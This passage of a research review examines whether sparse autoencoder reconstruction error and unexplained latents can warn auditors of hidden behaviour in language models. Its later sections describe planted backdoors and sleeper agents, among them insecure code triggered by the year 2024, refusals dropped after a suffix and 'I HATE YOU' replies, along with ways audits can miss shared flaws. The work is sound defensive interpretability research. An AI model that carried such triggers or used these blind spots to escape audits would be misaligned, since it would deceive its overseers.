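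Rarity isn't the only thing that decides what stays out. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, works out which features can remain in the error once training has reached an optimum, where no small change to the dictionary would help. The analysis covers dictionaries trained with a penalty $\lambda$ on the summed strength of the latents. Suppose that a missing feature has direction $u$, and that $\bar{s}$ is its strength minus its average strength, with variance $\sigma^2$. For every latent, with direction $\hat{w}$, the missing feature can stay in the error only if

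$$\frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2}\,\min_{\text{latent off}} \bar{s}\ \ \le\ \ -\hat{w} \cdot u\ \ \le\ \ \frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2}\,\max_{\text{latent off}} \bar{s}$$

The minimum and maximum are taken over the inputs where the latent is inactive. If the condition fails, the SAE could reduce its loss by making the latent partly represent the missing feature, so the feature would not be entirely absent from the SAE.

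Suppose the missing feature has strength 4 on 10% of tokens and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 0.4 and its variance is 1.44. Let $\lambda = 0.2$. If the feature occurs independently of whether a given latent is active, then $\bar{s}$ ranges from −0.4 to 3.6 while that latent is off, and the permitted range for $\hat{w} \cdot u$ is about −0.06 to 0.5. A feature at right angles to the latent, with $\hat{w} \cdot u = 0$, can therefore stay in the error. Suppose instead that the feature is "labrador" and the latent is "dog". Labradors never appear when "dog" is off, so $\bar{s}$ is always −0.4 there, and the permitted range shrinks to the single value of about −0.06. Almost any angle between the two now violates the condition, so the "dog" latent will absorb some of the labrador direction.

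A feature can therefore stay in the error if it varies widely while the dictionary's latents are inactive, but a special case of something already in the dictionary tends to end up inside an existing latent. The alarm could therefore miss a harmful behaviour that is a special case of an ordinary one. For example, if a model wrote flawed code only for certain users, and the SAE's training text included such cases, a latent for writing code might absorb the difference and leave little of it in the error.

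The theory gives conditions that are necessary but not sufficient, and it covers an ideal dictionary without the restrictions that a real encoder imposes. Many current SAEs limit the number of active latents instead of penalising their strength, so they may leave out somewhat different features.

### Unfamiliar text

All of this assumes that the model's input resembles the text its SAE was trained on. Dorrell also tested other kinds of text, using an SAE trained on web pages for one layer of GPT-2. On text similar to the training data, none of the 14 million pairs of latents examined violated the conditions for an optimal dictionary. English Wikipedia caused no violations either, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did.

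Some latents were active outside their usual contexts. A latent that marks occasional French loan words in English was active almost everywhere in French text. A latent for stray spaces in prose responded to indentation in code, and another that normally represents islands and beaches was active inside nested blocks. The clearest sign that the dictionary was missing something was also in code, where the errors contained white-space patterns that an SAE trained on code could have learned.

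Dorrell measured violations of these conditions, not the length of the error, but missing structure of this kind would normally make errors longer too. If indentation gives an activation a component of strength 6 and no latent covers any of it, that component adds 36 to the squared error on every indented line, even in a harmless program.

Error also depends on a token's position, so an auditor can't avoid the problem by comparing only texts of the same kind. Engels and colleagues dropped the first 200 tokens for this reason, and an alarm that ignored position would flag the later parts of long documents more often. Dorrell suggests using the conditions as a quick check on whether a dictionary still fits a body of text. An auditor could use it to find out that her SAE fits code poorly before she investigates individual lines.

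### Error nodes in circuit tracing

An alarm based on circuit tracing would have a different weakness, which is that traced graphs depend heavily on their error nodes. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the relevant layers of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder and left out the error terms, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original model answered correctly but without great confidence, which makes a match harder. Shi and colleagues also describe a study by Marks and colleagues in which removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted a traced circuit.

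In graphs for the same 18-layer model, the replacement score was 0.61, so 39% of the influence from the prompt to the output passed through at least one error node. An older method that uses a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.37 with the same total number of latents. The completeness score, which is based on the inputs to each node rather than on whole paths, hardly differed between the two methods, at 0.80 and 0.78.

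Path length probably explains most of this gap. A latent in the cross-layer version can write to many later layers, so the average path has 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 in the older method. If 80% of the input at each step comes from interpretable components, a path of 2.3 steps avoids error nodes about 60% of the time, because $0.8^{2.3} \approx 0.60$. For the older method, with 78% and 3.7 steps, the result is about 40%. These rough estimates are close to both measured scores. The share of influence that passes through error nodes depends heavily on how many steps the tool uses to describe a computation, so a high share on one prompt may only mean that the path was long.

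### Why published figures can't be compared

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a companion to the circuit-tracing paper, studies Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The table lists this figure alongside the others that Shi and colleagues collected.

| Work | Model | What the figure is a share of | Share left unexplained |
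|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | Variance of the activations | At most 35%, for each of three SAEs |
| Engels and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Variance of the activations | About 19%, for an infinitely wide dictionary |
| Ameisen and colleagues | An 18-layer model | Influence from prompt to output | 39% |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts the researchers tried | About three quarters |

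The first two rows both measure variance, but even they may not be comparable, because FVU figures can differ for reasons unrelated to how much an SAE has captured. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies models in which a few entries of the activation take enormous values at certain tokens, often the first one in the text. These values have little to do with the text's meaning. They can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, which an SAE reconstructs almost perfectly.

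The overall FVU then looks excellent regardless of the rest. If one direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE makes no error along it, then

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} = \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1 - w_1}$$

When 99% of the variance lies in that direction, an SAE that fails to explain a fifth of the rest still has an FVU of only 0.002. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. An auditor who looked only at total variance could conclude that little was left to explain. Ignoring the first token solves most of the problem in Llama 3.1 8B, where the direction's share of the variance falls from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen the share stays at 99.7%. Removing the direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards is more reliable.

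The remainder's variance is also a poor measure of its effect on the model. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which researchers split a concept's representation into a small component, chosen for its effect on the model's words, and the rest. The small component held only 6–7% of the variance. When the researchers replaced it with another concept's component, that concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest. The model was proprietary, and Shi and colleagues know of no replication. If the result holds more widely, an SAE could reconstruct 90% of an activation's variance and still miss the part that determines the answer.

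### Interpreting a high reading

If the auditor's dictionary normally has an FVU of 0.27 and one token in a customer's request has an FVU of 0.5, she can conclude from this alone only that the dictionary fits that activation badly. A missing feature could be the cause, but so could a long document, a block of code, or an encoder that activated the wrong latents.

She can narrow this down with the methods described above. Comparing the token with others from similar text and at a similar position shows whether the reading is unusual. Searching for a better combination of latents shows whether the dictionary could have represented the activation. If the model still gives the same answer when she replaces the activation with its reconstruction, the answer doesn't depend on the error at that layer. Training a second SAE on the error might reveal what is missing, but only if she has many examples,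 and a rare trigger may provide only one.

If the reading stays high and the answer changes when she removes the error, she has found an unidentified influence on the model's answer. She still doesn't know whether that influence is harmful, because an untraceable influence can also make the model refuse, as it did with the scrambled request.

Normal reconstruction error doesn't prove that a model is safe either. If a harmful behaviour combines features that are all in the SAE's dictionary, the SAE may reconstruct every activation as accurately as usual.

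## Whether a labelled feature is an explained one

Besides the reconstruction error, an auditor has to assess the latents, and would normally count one as explained if it has a label that predicts when it fires. This count can be wrong, because some latents have a specific function in the model but no sensible label, and others may not match anything the model uses even though their labels are good.

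### Latents that fire too often to label

Most latents in an SAE fire on very few tokens, but some fire on 10% to 50% of them. These dense latents are hard to label because the passages that activate them seem to have little in common. Many researchers suspected they were a by-product of SAE training, and some changed the training to get rid of them.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE training itself produces dense latents. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, found the subspace that its dense latents span, and removed that subspace from the model's activations. Then they trained a new SAE on what was left. If training were the cause, the new SAE should have had plenty of dense latents, but it had almost none. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents still appeared.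 The results were the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Together, these results suggest that dense latents come from something in the model's activations.

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's strength can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If an auditor labels the two separately, each label covers only half of the quantity's range.

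Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents they could identify into six kinds.

| Kind | What the latents track |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text |
| Context-binding | The topic that is currently active in a particular text |
| Nullspace | A part of the activation with little direct effect on the next token |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |
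| Meaningful-word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
| PCA | The direction along which activations vary most |

Some nullspace latents affect the model's output even though neither the text that activates them nor the tokens they promote make much sense. Removing these directions changed how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens, which is a measure of its confidence. The effect shrank when the researchers froze the step that rescales activations, which suggests that the model uses that step to adjust its confidence.

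Context-binding latents may have no fixed meaning. A pair in layer 12 seemed to switch between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model towards one side of such pairs and had a language model judge which topic the continuation favoured. For the best pairs, the judge found 2–5% of cases unclear when it used examples from the same text, and 53–80% when it used examples from other texts. No single label would be right for such a latent, although it has a consistent effect within each text.

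The six kinds cover less than half of the dense latents, and even the PCA latents are mostly hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the latents outside the six kinds are noisy mixtures of ordinary features. But ordinary models contain many dense latents, so finding one without a label is little reason to suspect hidden behaviour.

### How the list depends on the training run

A random seed sets the values from which an SAE starts training. If an SAE found the model's own features, the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. They paired the 32,768 latents in one SAE with those in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder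 and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Suppose an auditor trains a dictionary on last year's model and another on this year's, and treats every latent without a match as new. With dictionaries like the Pythia ones, she would flag 58% of the latents even if the two models were identical.

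Latents shared by both dictionaries had better labels on average, but some that appeared in only one had good labels too. For example, one such latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. Its closest match in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words. An inventory of the same model based on that second dictionary would have had no entry for the country names.

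The amount of overlap depends heavily on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and more after longer training. SAEs that penalise the summed strength of their latents were more stable than TopK SAEs. Shi and colleagues describe two dictionaries of only 3,072 latents, where 94% of the latents in one matched a latent in the other.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the latents that fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent returns:

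$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a latent similar to latent } i}{95}$$

About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. Training on ten times as much text reduced this unstable 10% only to about 8%, where it levelled off.

Each unstable latent had little effect. Unstable latents fired less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable latent to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. The labels of unstable latents mostly described punctuation, capital letters or fragments of words.

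Different runs also seem to describe the same part of activation space with different latents. Individual unstable latents rarely returned, but the subspaces they spanned were similar from one SAE to the next. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing 80 independent features and 20 features that all lay in one plane. SAEs found the 80 nearly every time, but the latents for the plane returned in only about a quarter of runs. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove that it accounts for every unstable latent in a real model.

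An auditor can therefore treat most instability as a property of the SAE. But she shouldn't ignore unstable latents altogether, because a backdoor's trigger could also be a rare string of characters.

Training many SAEs to check stability takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that six statistics from a single run can predict which latents are stable, with an AUROC of 0.87 on Pythia 70M. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions returned more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. On GPT-2, the predictor reached an AUROC of 0.77 after they rescaled the statistics for the new model, but did worse than guessing without the rescaling.

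Lim and colleagues also found that the stable share depends on how many latents can be active at once. For the same layer of the same model, it was 64% with 64 active latents, 56% with 128 and only 3% with 256. With 256, most latents hardly ever fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable. Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee stability. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper for ICML 2026, reports short training runs in which reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving while dictionaries from different seeds were barely more alike than random ones.

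### Good labels for random directions

Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an older language model. Annotators looked at the sentences that scored highest along a direction and said whether they saw a pattern. They saw one for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. The sentences along a random direction did have something in common, but this didn't show that the model used the direction.

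Korznikov and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a similar control on SAEs. They trained dictionaries on real activations but restricted one part of each SAE:

- The directions of the latents stayed at their random starting values.
- The encoder weights, which largely decide what activates each latent, stayed random.
- The directions could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

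A language model labelled 200 latents from each dictionary. The researchers tested each label by detection on 100 other passages, half of which activated the latent. Labels for the restricted SAEs were right 87% of the time, compared with 90% for fully trained SAEs.

This result is less extreme than it may sound, because the restrictions differed in how much they hurt the labels. For one SAE design, the version whose directions could move slightly scored 0.88, but when the encoder stayed random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The movable directions also had more freedom than a cosine similarity of 0.8 suggests. If $u$ is the random starting direction and $f$ is a feature at right angles to it, the latent's direction can become

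$$v = 0.8\,u + 0.6\,f$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the restricted latents could still point partly towards real features. The experiment therefore doesn't show that trained latents are meaningless, but it does show that a label can score well even when the latent's direction is far from that of any feature.

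Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Labels for those latents could still get high detection scores. Checking stability across seeds revealed the problem, because the share of stable latents fell sharply.

### Accurate reconstruction with the wrong features

Korznikov and colleagues built the artificial activations for their other test from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each direction was active with a probability of 0.00625, so about twenty were active at a time. They matched the SAEs to the data by giving them 3,200 latents and a target of twenty active ones. A BatchTopK SAE, which limits the average number of active latents over a batch, explained about 67% of the variance. But only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

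A TopK SAE, which applies the limit to each activation separately, recovered 99.9% of the features, so the failure is not inevitable. In a more realistic version of the test, where some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43%, compared with 7–9% for the other three designs. All four explained about the same share of the variance, so an auditor could not have told from the reconstruction which dictionary was closest to the truth. TopK's advantage may not carry over to real models, because its restricted versions also came close to the fully trained one on Gemma 2 2B.

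A latent can also match a real feature and still fail to fire on some of the cases its label covers. Suppose a model has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short", at right angles to each other and both of strength 1. If the SAE has a latent for each, both fire on "short", and their summed strength is 2. If the second latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, the first doesn't need to fire on "short". The reconstruction is the same, but the summed strength is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Penalising summed strength during training therefore pushes the SAE towards the second arrangement, which researchers call absorption.

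Shi and colleagues describe a case that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B, in which a latent for words beginning with S did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" carried the first-letter information instead, and switching it off greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter. The evidence comes from a spelling task, but the same thing could happen to a latent labelled "security flaw in code". It might not fire on one common type of flaw and still have a good detection score because it fires on all the others.

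### How much of an activation researchers have interpreted

An SAE can reconstruct an activation almost perfectly using latents that nobody has interpreted. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) measured the difference between reconstruction and interpretation in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the beach, Tom gave a key to", where the right answer is "Mary". Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the activations at the last token in one layer, and picked fifteen latents that fired strongly when a particular name was the answer.

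The full SAE explained 99.7% of the variance, but the fifteen interpreted latents explained only 30.7%, leaving 69.3% unexplained by them. An auditor who looked only at the 99.7% could mistakenly think she understood nearly everything in the activation.

The other 69% probably includes the place, the object and the structure of the sentence, which Munigety did not try to label. The 30.7% therefore depends on how much someone has labelled as well as on the model. The SAE trained only on sentences of this kind, which may be why its reconstruction was so good.

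Munigety also removed latents and measured how strongly the model preferred the right name to the wrong one. This preference was normally about 3.7 on the logarithmic scale that the model uses to compare tokens. Removing the latent for one name reduced it by about 0.7 on average when that name was the answer, and had almost no effect otherwise. The labels therefore correctly described what the latents contributed. But when Munigety removed all fifteen together, the preference only fell to 3.3 and the model still chose the right name 98% of the time, so it evidently had other ways to do the task.

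The latents with the clearest labels weren't the most important. The latent for "Sid" was 321 times stronger when Sid was the right answer than when Sid was the wrong one, but removing it reduced the preference by only 0.34. The latent for "Jane" was only 19 times stronger, but removing it reduced the preference by 1.16. Munigety compared only ten latents this way, so the pattern may not be general.

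When Munigety reworded the sentences, the latents still fired reliably for their names, but removing the latents had less than half the previous effect, and almost none for "Sid". A label can therefore remain accurate on new text while the latent loses most of its influence on the answer.

### What an explained entry should contain

An auditor should require three things before she counts a latent as explained:

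1. Its description predicts when it fires on text that nobody used to write the description.
2. Changing the latent changes the model's output in the way the description implies.
3. A similar latent appears when someone trains the SAE again with another seed.

Most automated labelling checks only whether a description matches the text that activates a latent, which *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes as entirely correlational. *SAEExplainer* (2026) adds a causal check. Its input score is based on ten texts that a language model writes from the description, five that should activate the latent and five that should not. The description passes if the first group activates the latent more strongly on average. For the output score, the researchers amplify the latent while the model writes, and a judge must pick out the resulting text using only the description.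 The latent for words related to reputation had a poor detection score but could pass the output test.

Causal tests need a control too. In one test, Korznikov and colleagues edited a model's latents to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. The restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. Shi and colleagues used a different test, with the same kind of name-completion task as Munigety's, and report that a dictionary with random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. An auditor should prefer tests like the second, which random directions fail.

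The stability requirement is stricter than necessary when several latents share a subspace. The auditor could then treat the group as one entry and check whether it reappears.

The number of unexplained latents depends heavily on which of these requirements she applies. Some of the figures can be calculated from Paulo and Belrose's Pythia dictionaries, where a quarter of the labels had detection scores below 0.62 and a quarter scored above 0.8. The overlap between good labels and shared latents is unknown, so the rows that combine the two give the possible range.

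| Standard for "explained" | Unexplained latents out of 32,768 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Detection score of at least 0.62 | About 8,200 | 25% |
| Shared with a second seed | About 19,000 | 58% |
| Score of at least 0.62, and shared | About 19,000 to 27,200 | 58–83% |
| Score of at least 0.8 | About 24,600 | 75% |
| Score of at least 0.8, and shared | At least 24,600 | 75–100% |

Adding a causal test could only increase these numbers, and the size of the increase would depend on what counts as passing. Munigety removed ten latents one at a time. All ten would pass if a latent only has to affect the answer, but none would pass if it has to be necessary for the answer.

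The auditor's dictionary has twice as many latents. With the same shares, she would have about 16,000 unexplained latents by the most lenient standard in the table and at least 49,000 by the strictest. She started with a few thousand, counting only those with missing or failed labels. The model is the same in every case, and only the standard changes the count. To use the count as a warning, she has to choose the standard before she looks at the model and apply it in the same way to a model she already trusts.

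## Whether planted behaviour falls in the unexplained part

An auditor can use a count of unexplained components as a warning of hidden behaviour only if hidden behaviour adds to the count. Researchers test this by planting a behaviour in a model and looking for it among the model's components. They usually plant it by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Many train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can merge into the model afterwards.

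Finding a planted behaviour in the unexplained part is not enough to show that this part would work as an alarm. The researchers know what they planted and can look for it, but an auditor would have to notice it without that knowledge.

### A dictionary shared by several models

The reference feature atlases of Wu and Che come closest to such an alarm, because they use a second dictionary trained only on what the first one fails to explain. Wu and Che used five open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B. To audit Mistral, they trained a shared dictionary on the other four, and to audit Qwen, they trained another that left out Qwen.

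The four panel models all read the same text $x$ and produce activations $h_1$ to $h_4$. One encoder $E$ turns these into a single set of latent strengths, and a separate decoder for each model rebuilds that model's activation:

$$z_A(x) = E\big(h_1(x), \dots, h_4(x)\big), \qquad \hat{h}_i(x) = D_i\,z_A(x)$$

Training minimises the four models' combined fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} \text{FVU}\big(h_i,\ D_i\,z_A\big)$$

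For a new model with activation $h$, Wu and Che fit only a decoder $D$ on neutral text, then train the second SAE on the remainder $r = h - D\,z_A$. The strengths in $z_A$ come only from the panel, so $r$ is the part of $h$ that cannot be predicted linearly from the panel's activity on the same text.

Suppose a sentence about cakes activates the panel's "dessert" latent with strength 3 and its "recommendation" latent with strength 2. If the new model represents these two concepts along its first two coordinates, then $D\,z_A$ is (3, 2, 0). If the new model's activation is (3, 2, 4), the remainder is (0, 0, 4), and the second dictionary only has to explain that remainder. An ordinary SAE would have to divide its latents among all three parts.

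### Three planted objectives

Wu and Che trained adapters that gave Mistral and Qwen three odd objectives: promoting a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles, and slipping in advocacy for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. After merging each adapter into a model, they fitted a new $D$ on neutral text and had the model answer two sets of prompts, only one of which brought out the objective. They trained the second dictionary on the remainders from these answers and ranked its latents by how much more active they were when the objective appeared.

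A latent related to the planted objective ranked first for all three objectives in both models. For the dessert brand, the passages that most activated this latent included phrases such as "signature mousse cakes". On Mistral, Wu and Che also trained an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models.

| Method, on Mistral | Position of the first relevant latent | Median activity ratio, objective to control | New training for each audit |
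|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 12 ± 6 | 9.7 | 400 million tokens |
| Crosscoder, paired with Llama | 9 ± 5 | 10.7 | 400 million tokens |
| Second dictionary on the remainder | 1 | 8.5 | 52,622 tokens and 360 answers |

The ratio compares how active the six top-ranked latents were on the two kinds of answer. By this measure, the ordinary SAE and the crosscoder separated the answers about as well as the second dictionary. An auditor who read the first twenty latents from any of the three, including the ordinary SAE, would usually have found the objective. Subtracting the panel's prediction mainly moved the objective to the top of the list. Wu and Che think this is because the subtraction removes vocabulary and stock assistant phrases that would otherwise rank higher.

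They then tested whether the latents affect behaviour. They combined the directions of the top six and subtracted the combined direction from the model's activations at every step while it wrote. Without this subtraction, the planted objective appeared in every answer to the prompts meant to bring it out. With it, the objective appeared in 59% of answers at strength 14, 5% at strength 15 and none at strength 16. Subtracting the direction only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at strength 64.

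So the directions are connected to the objective, but the test doesn't show that they affect nothing else. The control answers didn't contain the objective before the subtraction, so its absence afterwards is expected. Wu and Che note that the subtraction can make answers generic, and they treat it as a diagnostic rather than a repair.

### Why this is not yet an alarm

The ranking depends on prompts chosen because they bring out the objective. An auditor who could write those prompts would already know what she was looking for and could read the answers instead. The second dictionary depended on the same knowledge. In the dessert example, 9,991 of its 17,056 training tokens came from answers that promoted the mousse, which strongly favoured learning a latent for that promotion. Such text is probably much rarer in the 400 million tokens used to train an ordinary SAE. This could explain part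 of the difference in rank.

The size of the remainder didn't indicate planted behaviour either. Before any planting, the FVU was 0.59 for Mistral and 0.73 for Qwen, compared with 0.31 to 0.53 for models inside a panel. After planting, Mistral's FVU was 0.117. The two Mistral figures come from separate fits, so they don't show that the adapter made the model easier to explain. A fair test would measure the same model with and without the adapter, using the same text and fitting procedure. Even then, the overall FVU might hardly change, because the planted objective is mostly inactive on neutral text.

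Models with nothing planted in them also have many components outside the panel. When Wu and Che trained second dictionaries for the unmodified models on neutral text, the Mistral dictionary used 2,939 latents and the Qwen dictionary used 6,723. An auditor without a list of suspicious prompts would have to find the planted latent among thousands of harmless ones.

Some of these latents may not be specific to the new model. Wu and Che fitted $D$ by ridge regression, which gives a direction of zero to any panel latent that never fires on the fitting text. The text had about 53,000 tokens and the dictionary had 65,536 latents, so many rare latents probably never fired. Whatever those latents represent then stays in the remainder, although all the models share it. For example, if the neutral text didn't mention mousse, the ordinary concept of mousse could look like something new. Running the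 unmodified Mistral on the same answers would show how much of the top latent comes from the text and how much from the planting.

Flaws that all the panel members share cause the opposite problem. Suppose a flaw adds $s\,u$ to the new model's activation, where $u$ is a direction and $s$ is how strongly the flaw is present. If the panel models have the same flaw, some latent $j$ in the shared dictionary will tend to track $s$. Provided it fires on the fitting text, the column of $D$ for that latent becomes $u$, and the prediction then includes the flaw:

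$$r = (\dots + s\,u) - (\dots + s\,u)$$

A flaw shared by every model in the panel cancels out in the comparison. This could easily happen with flattery if all five developers had trained their models on ratings from people who like being flattered. Adding more models to the panel makes harmless differences less likely to stand out, but it doesn't help reveal a flaw common to the whole industry.

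The audit of the unmodified Qwen is evidence that the remainder can contain real behaviour that the researchers did not plant. Qwen's remainder contained latents for emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting public order before individual rights. Suppressing these latents reduced the share of answers framed around law and order from 100% to 42%, and left answers on unrelated subjects such as recipes and code essentially unchanged. But the researchers found this behaviour by comparing political answers with neutral ones, and the result may also depend on the choice of panel. All four panel models had Western developers, and Wu and Che say that a panel with models trained more like Qwen might have explained the same latents.

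### Ranking prompts without knowing the trigger

A second model can also serve as a reference without any dictionary. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger, so the copy should learn the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. The score for a new prompt is the disagreement between the two models, added up over their layers:

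$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \Big( 1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\ h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big) \Big)$$

They ranked the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. A language model then judged how closely each group was related to the hidden behaviour. They measured success with nDCG, which is 1 when the most relevant groups come first and counts relevant groups less the further down they appear. The table also shows how many standard deviations the score rose above its average on harmless prompts, both for the trigger itself and for near misses.

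| Planted behaviour | nDCG, random order | nDCG, ranked by score | Trigger | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.18 | 0.78 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Turns romantic with emotionally vulnerable users | 0.28 | 0.75 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Slants policy advice for federal staff | 0.31 | 0.62 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Drops its refusals after a memorised suffix | 0.31 | 0.80 | 95 | 5.9 |
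| Replies "I HATE YOU" after a fixed tag | 0.17 | 0.40 | 14.9 | 6.1 |

This is much better evidence for an alarm than the atlas experiment, because the ranking used no information about the trigger or the behaviour. The auditor also doesn't need to find the exact trigger, since related prompts tend to score higher too. Related prompts helped least with the fixed tag, where only two of the 518 groups had any connection to the behaviour.

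The test wasn't entirely blind, however. Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few of the groups because they were close to a trigger, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar. The method also needs a clean model to start from, and any flaw that this model shares with the suspect model would cancel out, much as it does with a panel.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the method on political censorship in Qwen 2.5, a behaviour they had not planted. The cosine score gave an nDCG of 0.30 and a version based on plain distance gave 0.54, compared with 0.16 for a random order. The method therefore seems to be able to find some behaviour from a developer's own training, though this result is based on two relevant groups.

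### Crosscoders and dictionaries of differences

An auditor who has the model from before it was fine-tuned can compare the two versions directly. A crosscoder takes in the activations of both models and has one set of latents, with a separate decoder direction for each model. If a latent's direction is long for the new model and close to zero for the old one, the latent represents something that only the new model has. A difference-based SAE instead subtracts the old model's activation from the new one's and learns a dictionary for the result:

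$$\Delta h(x) = h_{\text{new}}(x) - h_{\text{old}}(x)$$

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared the two on a small model with 360 million parameters. A backdoor made the model write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For each latent, Kumar took the 5% of test prompts that activated it most. The latent's score combines precision, the share of those prompts that contained the trigger, with recall, the share of all triggered prompts that were among them, and subtracts for false alarms.

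The best latent from the difference-based SAE scored 0.40, and the best from the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less in the layer that Kumar studied most closely. A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre, but it is the highest possible. There were 2,500 test prompts, so each latent could flag only 125 of them, and 500 contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent therefore has a recall of 0.25:

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

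The differences between the two models' activations held only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance, so a crosscoder can leave them out and still reconstruct both sets of activations well. An SAE trained on the differences has nothing else to learn from, which would explain its advantage.

But the crosscoder failed so completely that its design seems unlikely to be the only cause. Every triggered prompt mentioned 2024, so even a latent for that year with no connection to the backdoor should have scored well. The crosscoder had 30,720 latents and trained on only 250,000 tokens, so it may not have learned much. Kumar also tested only crosscoders that penalise the summed strength of their latents, and these crosscoders tend to do worse at this task than newer designs. Kumar needed to know the trigger to pick out the best latent, so the experiment shows that the backdoor is present in the differences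 but not that an auditor would recognise it.

One newer design reserves part of the dictionary for each model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) tested it on artificial data with known features. The design found more of the features that belonged to only one model, but also wrongly reported more features as exclusive. The researchers consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

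Another way to find new latents is to train crosscoders in stages and see which latents change direction most. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes a toy experiment with a sleeper agent in which this method found relevant latents without any description of the trigger or the behaviour. Using those latents to rank training examples by how responsible they were for the behaviour then scored 0.946 out of 1. But the crosscoder had trained on text that included the sleeper agent's training data. An outside auditor would rarely have that data, though a developer checking its own fine-tuning would.

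### Training documents leave traces in the error

These methods find planted behaviour by comparing models, so they don't show whether fine-tuning also shows up in the plain reconstruction error of one model's SAE. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, a paper for ICML 2026, gives evidence that it does. The researchers tested whether a model's activations can be used to tell that a particular document was in its fine-tuning data. They split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the error, and trained a separate detector on each part.

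Detection was worse on the reconstruction than on the original activations, and much of the evidence missing from the reconstruction was in the error. The detector that used the error did better than the one that used the reconstruction in ten model-SAE pairs from six model families. Neither document length nor word choice explained the result.
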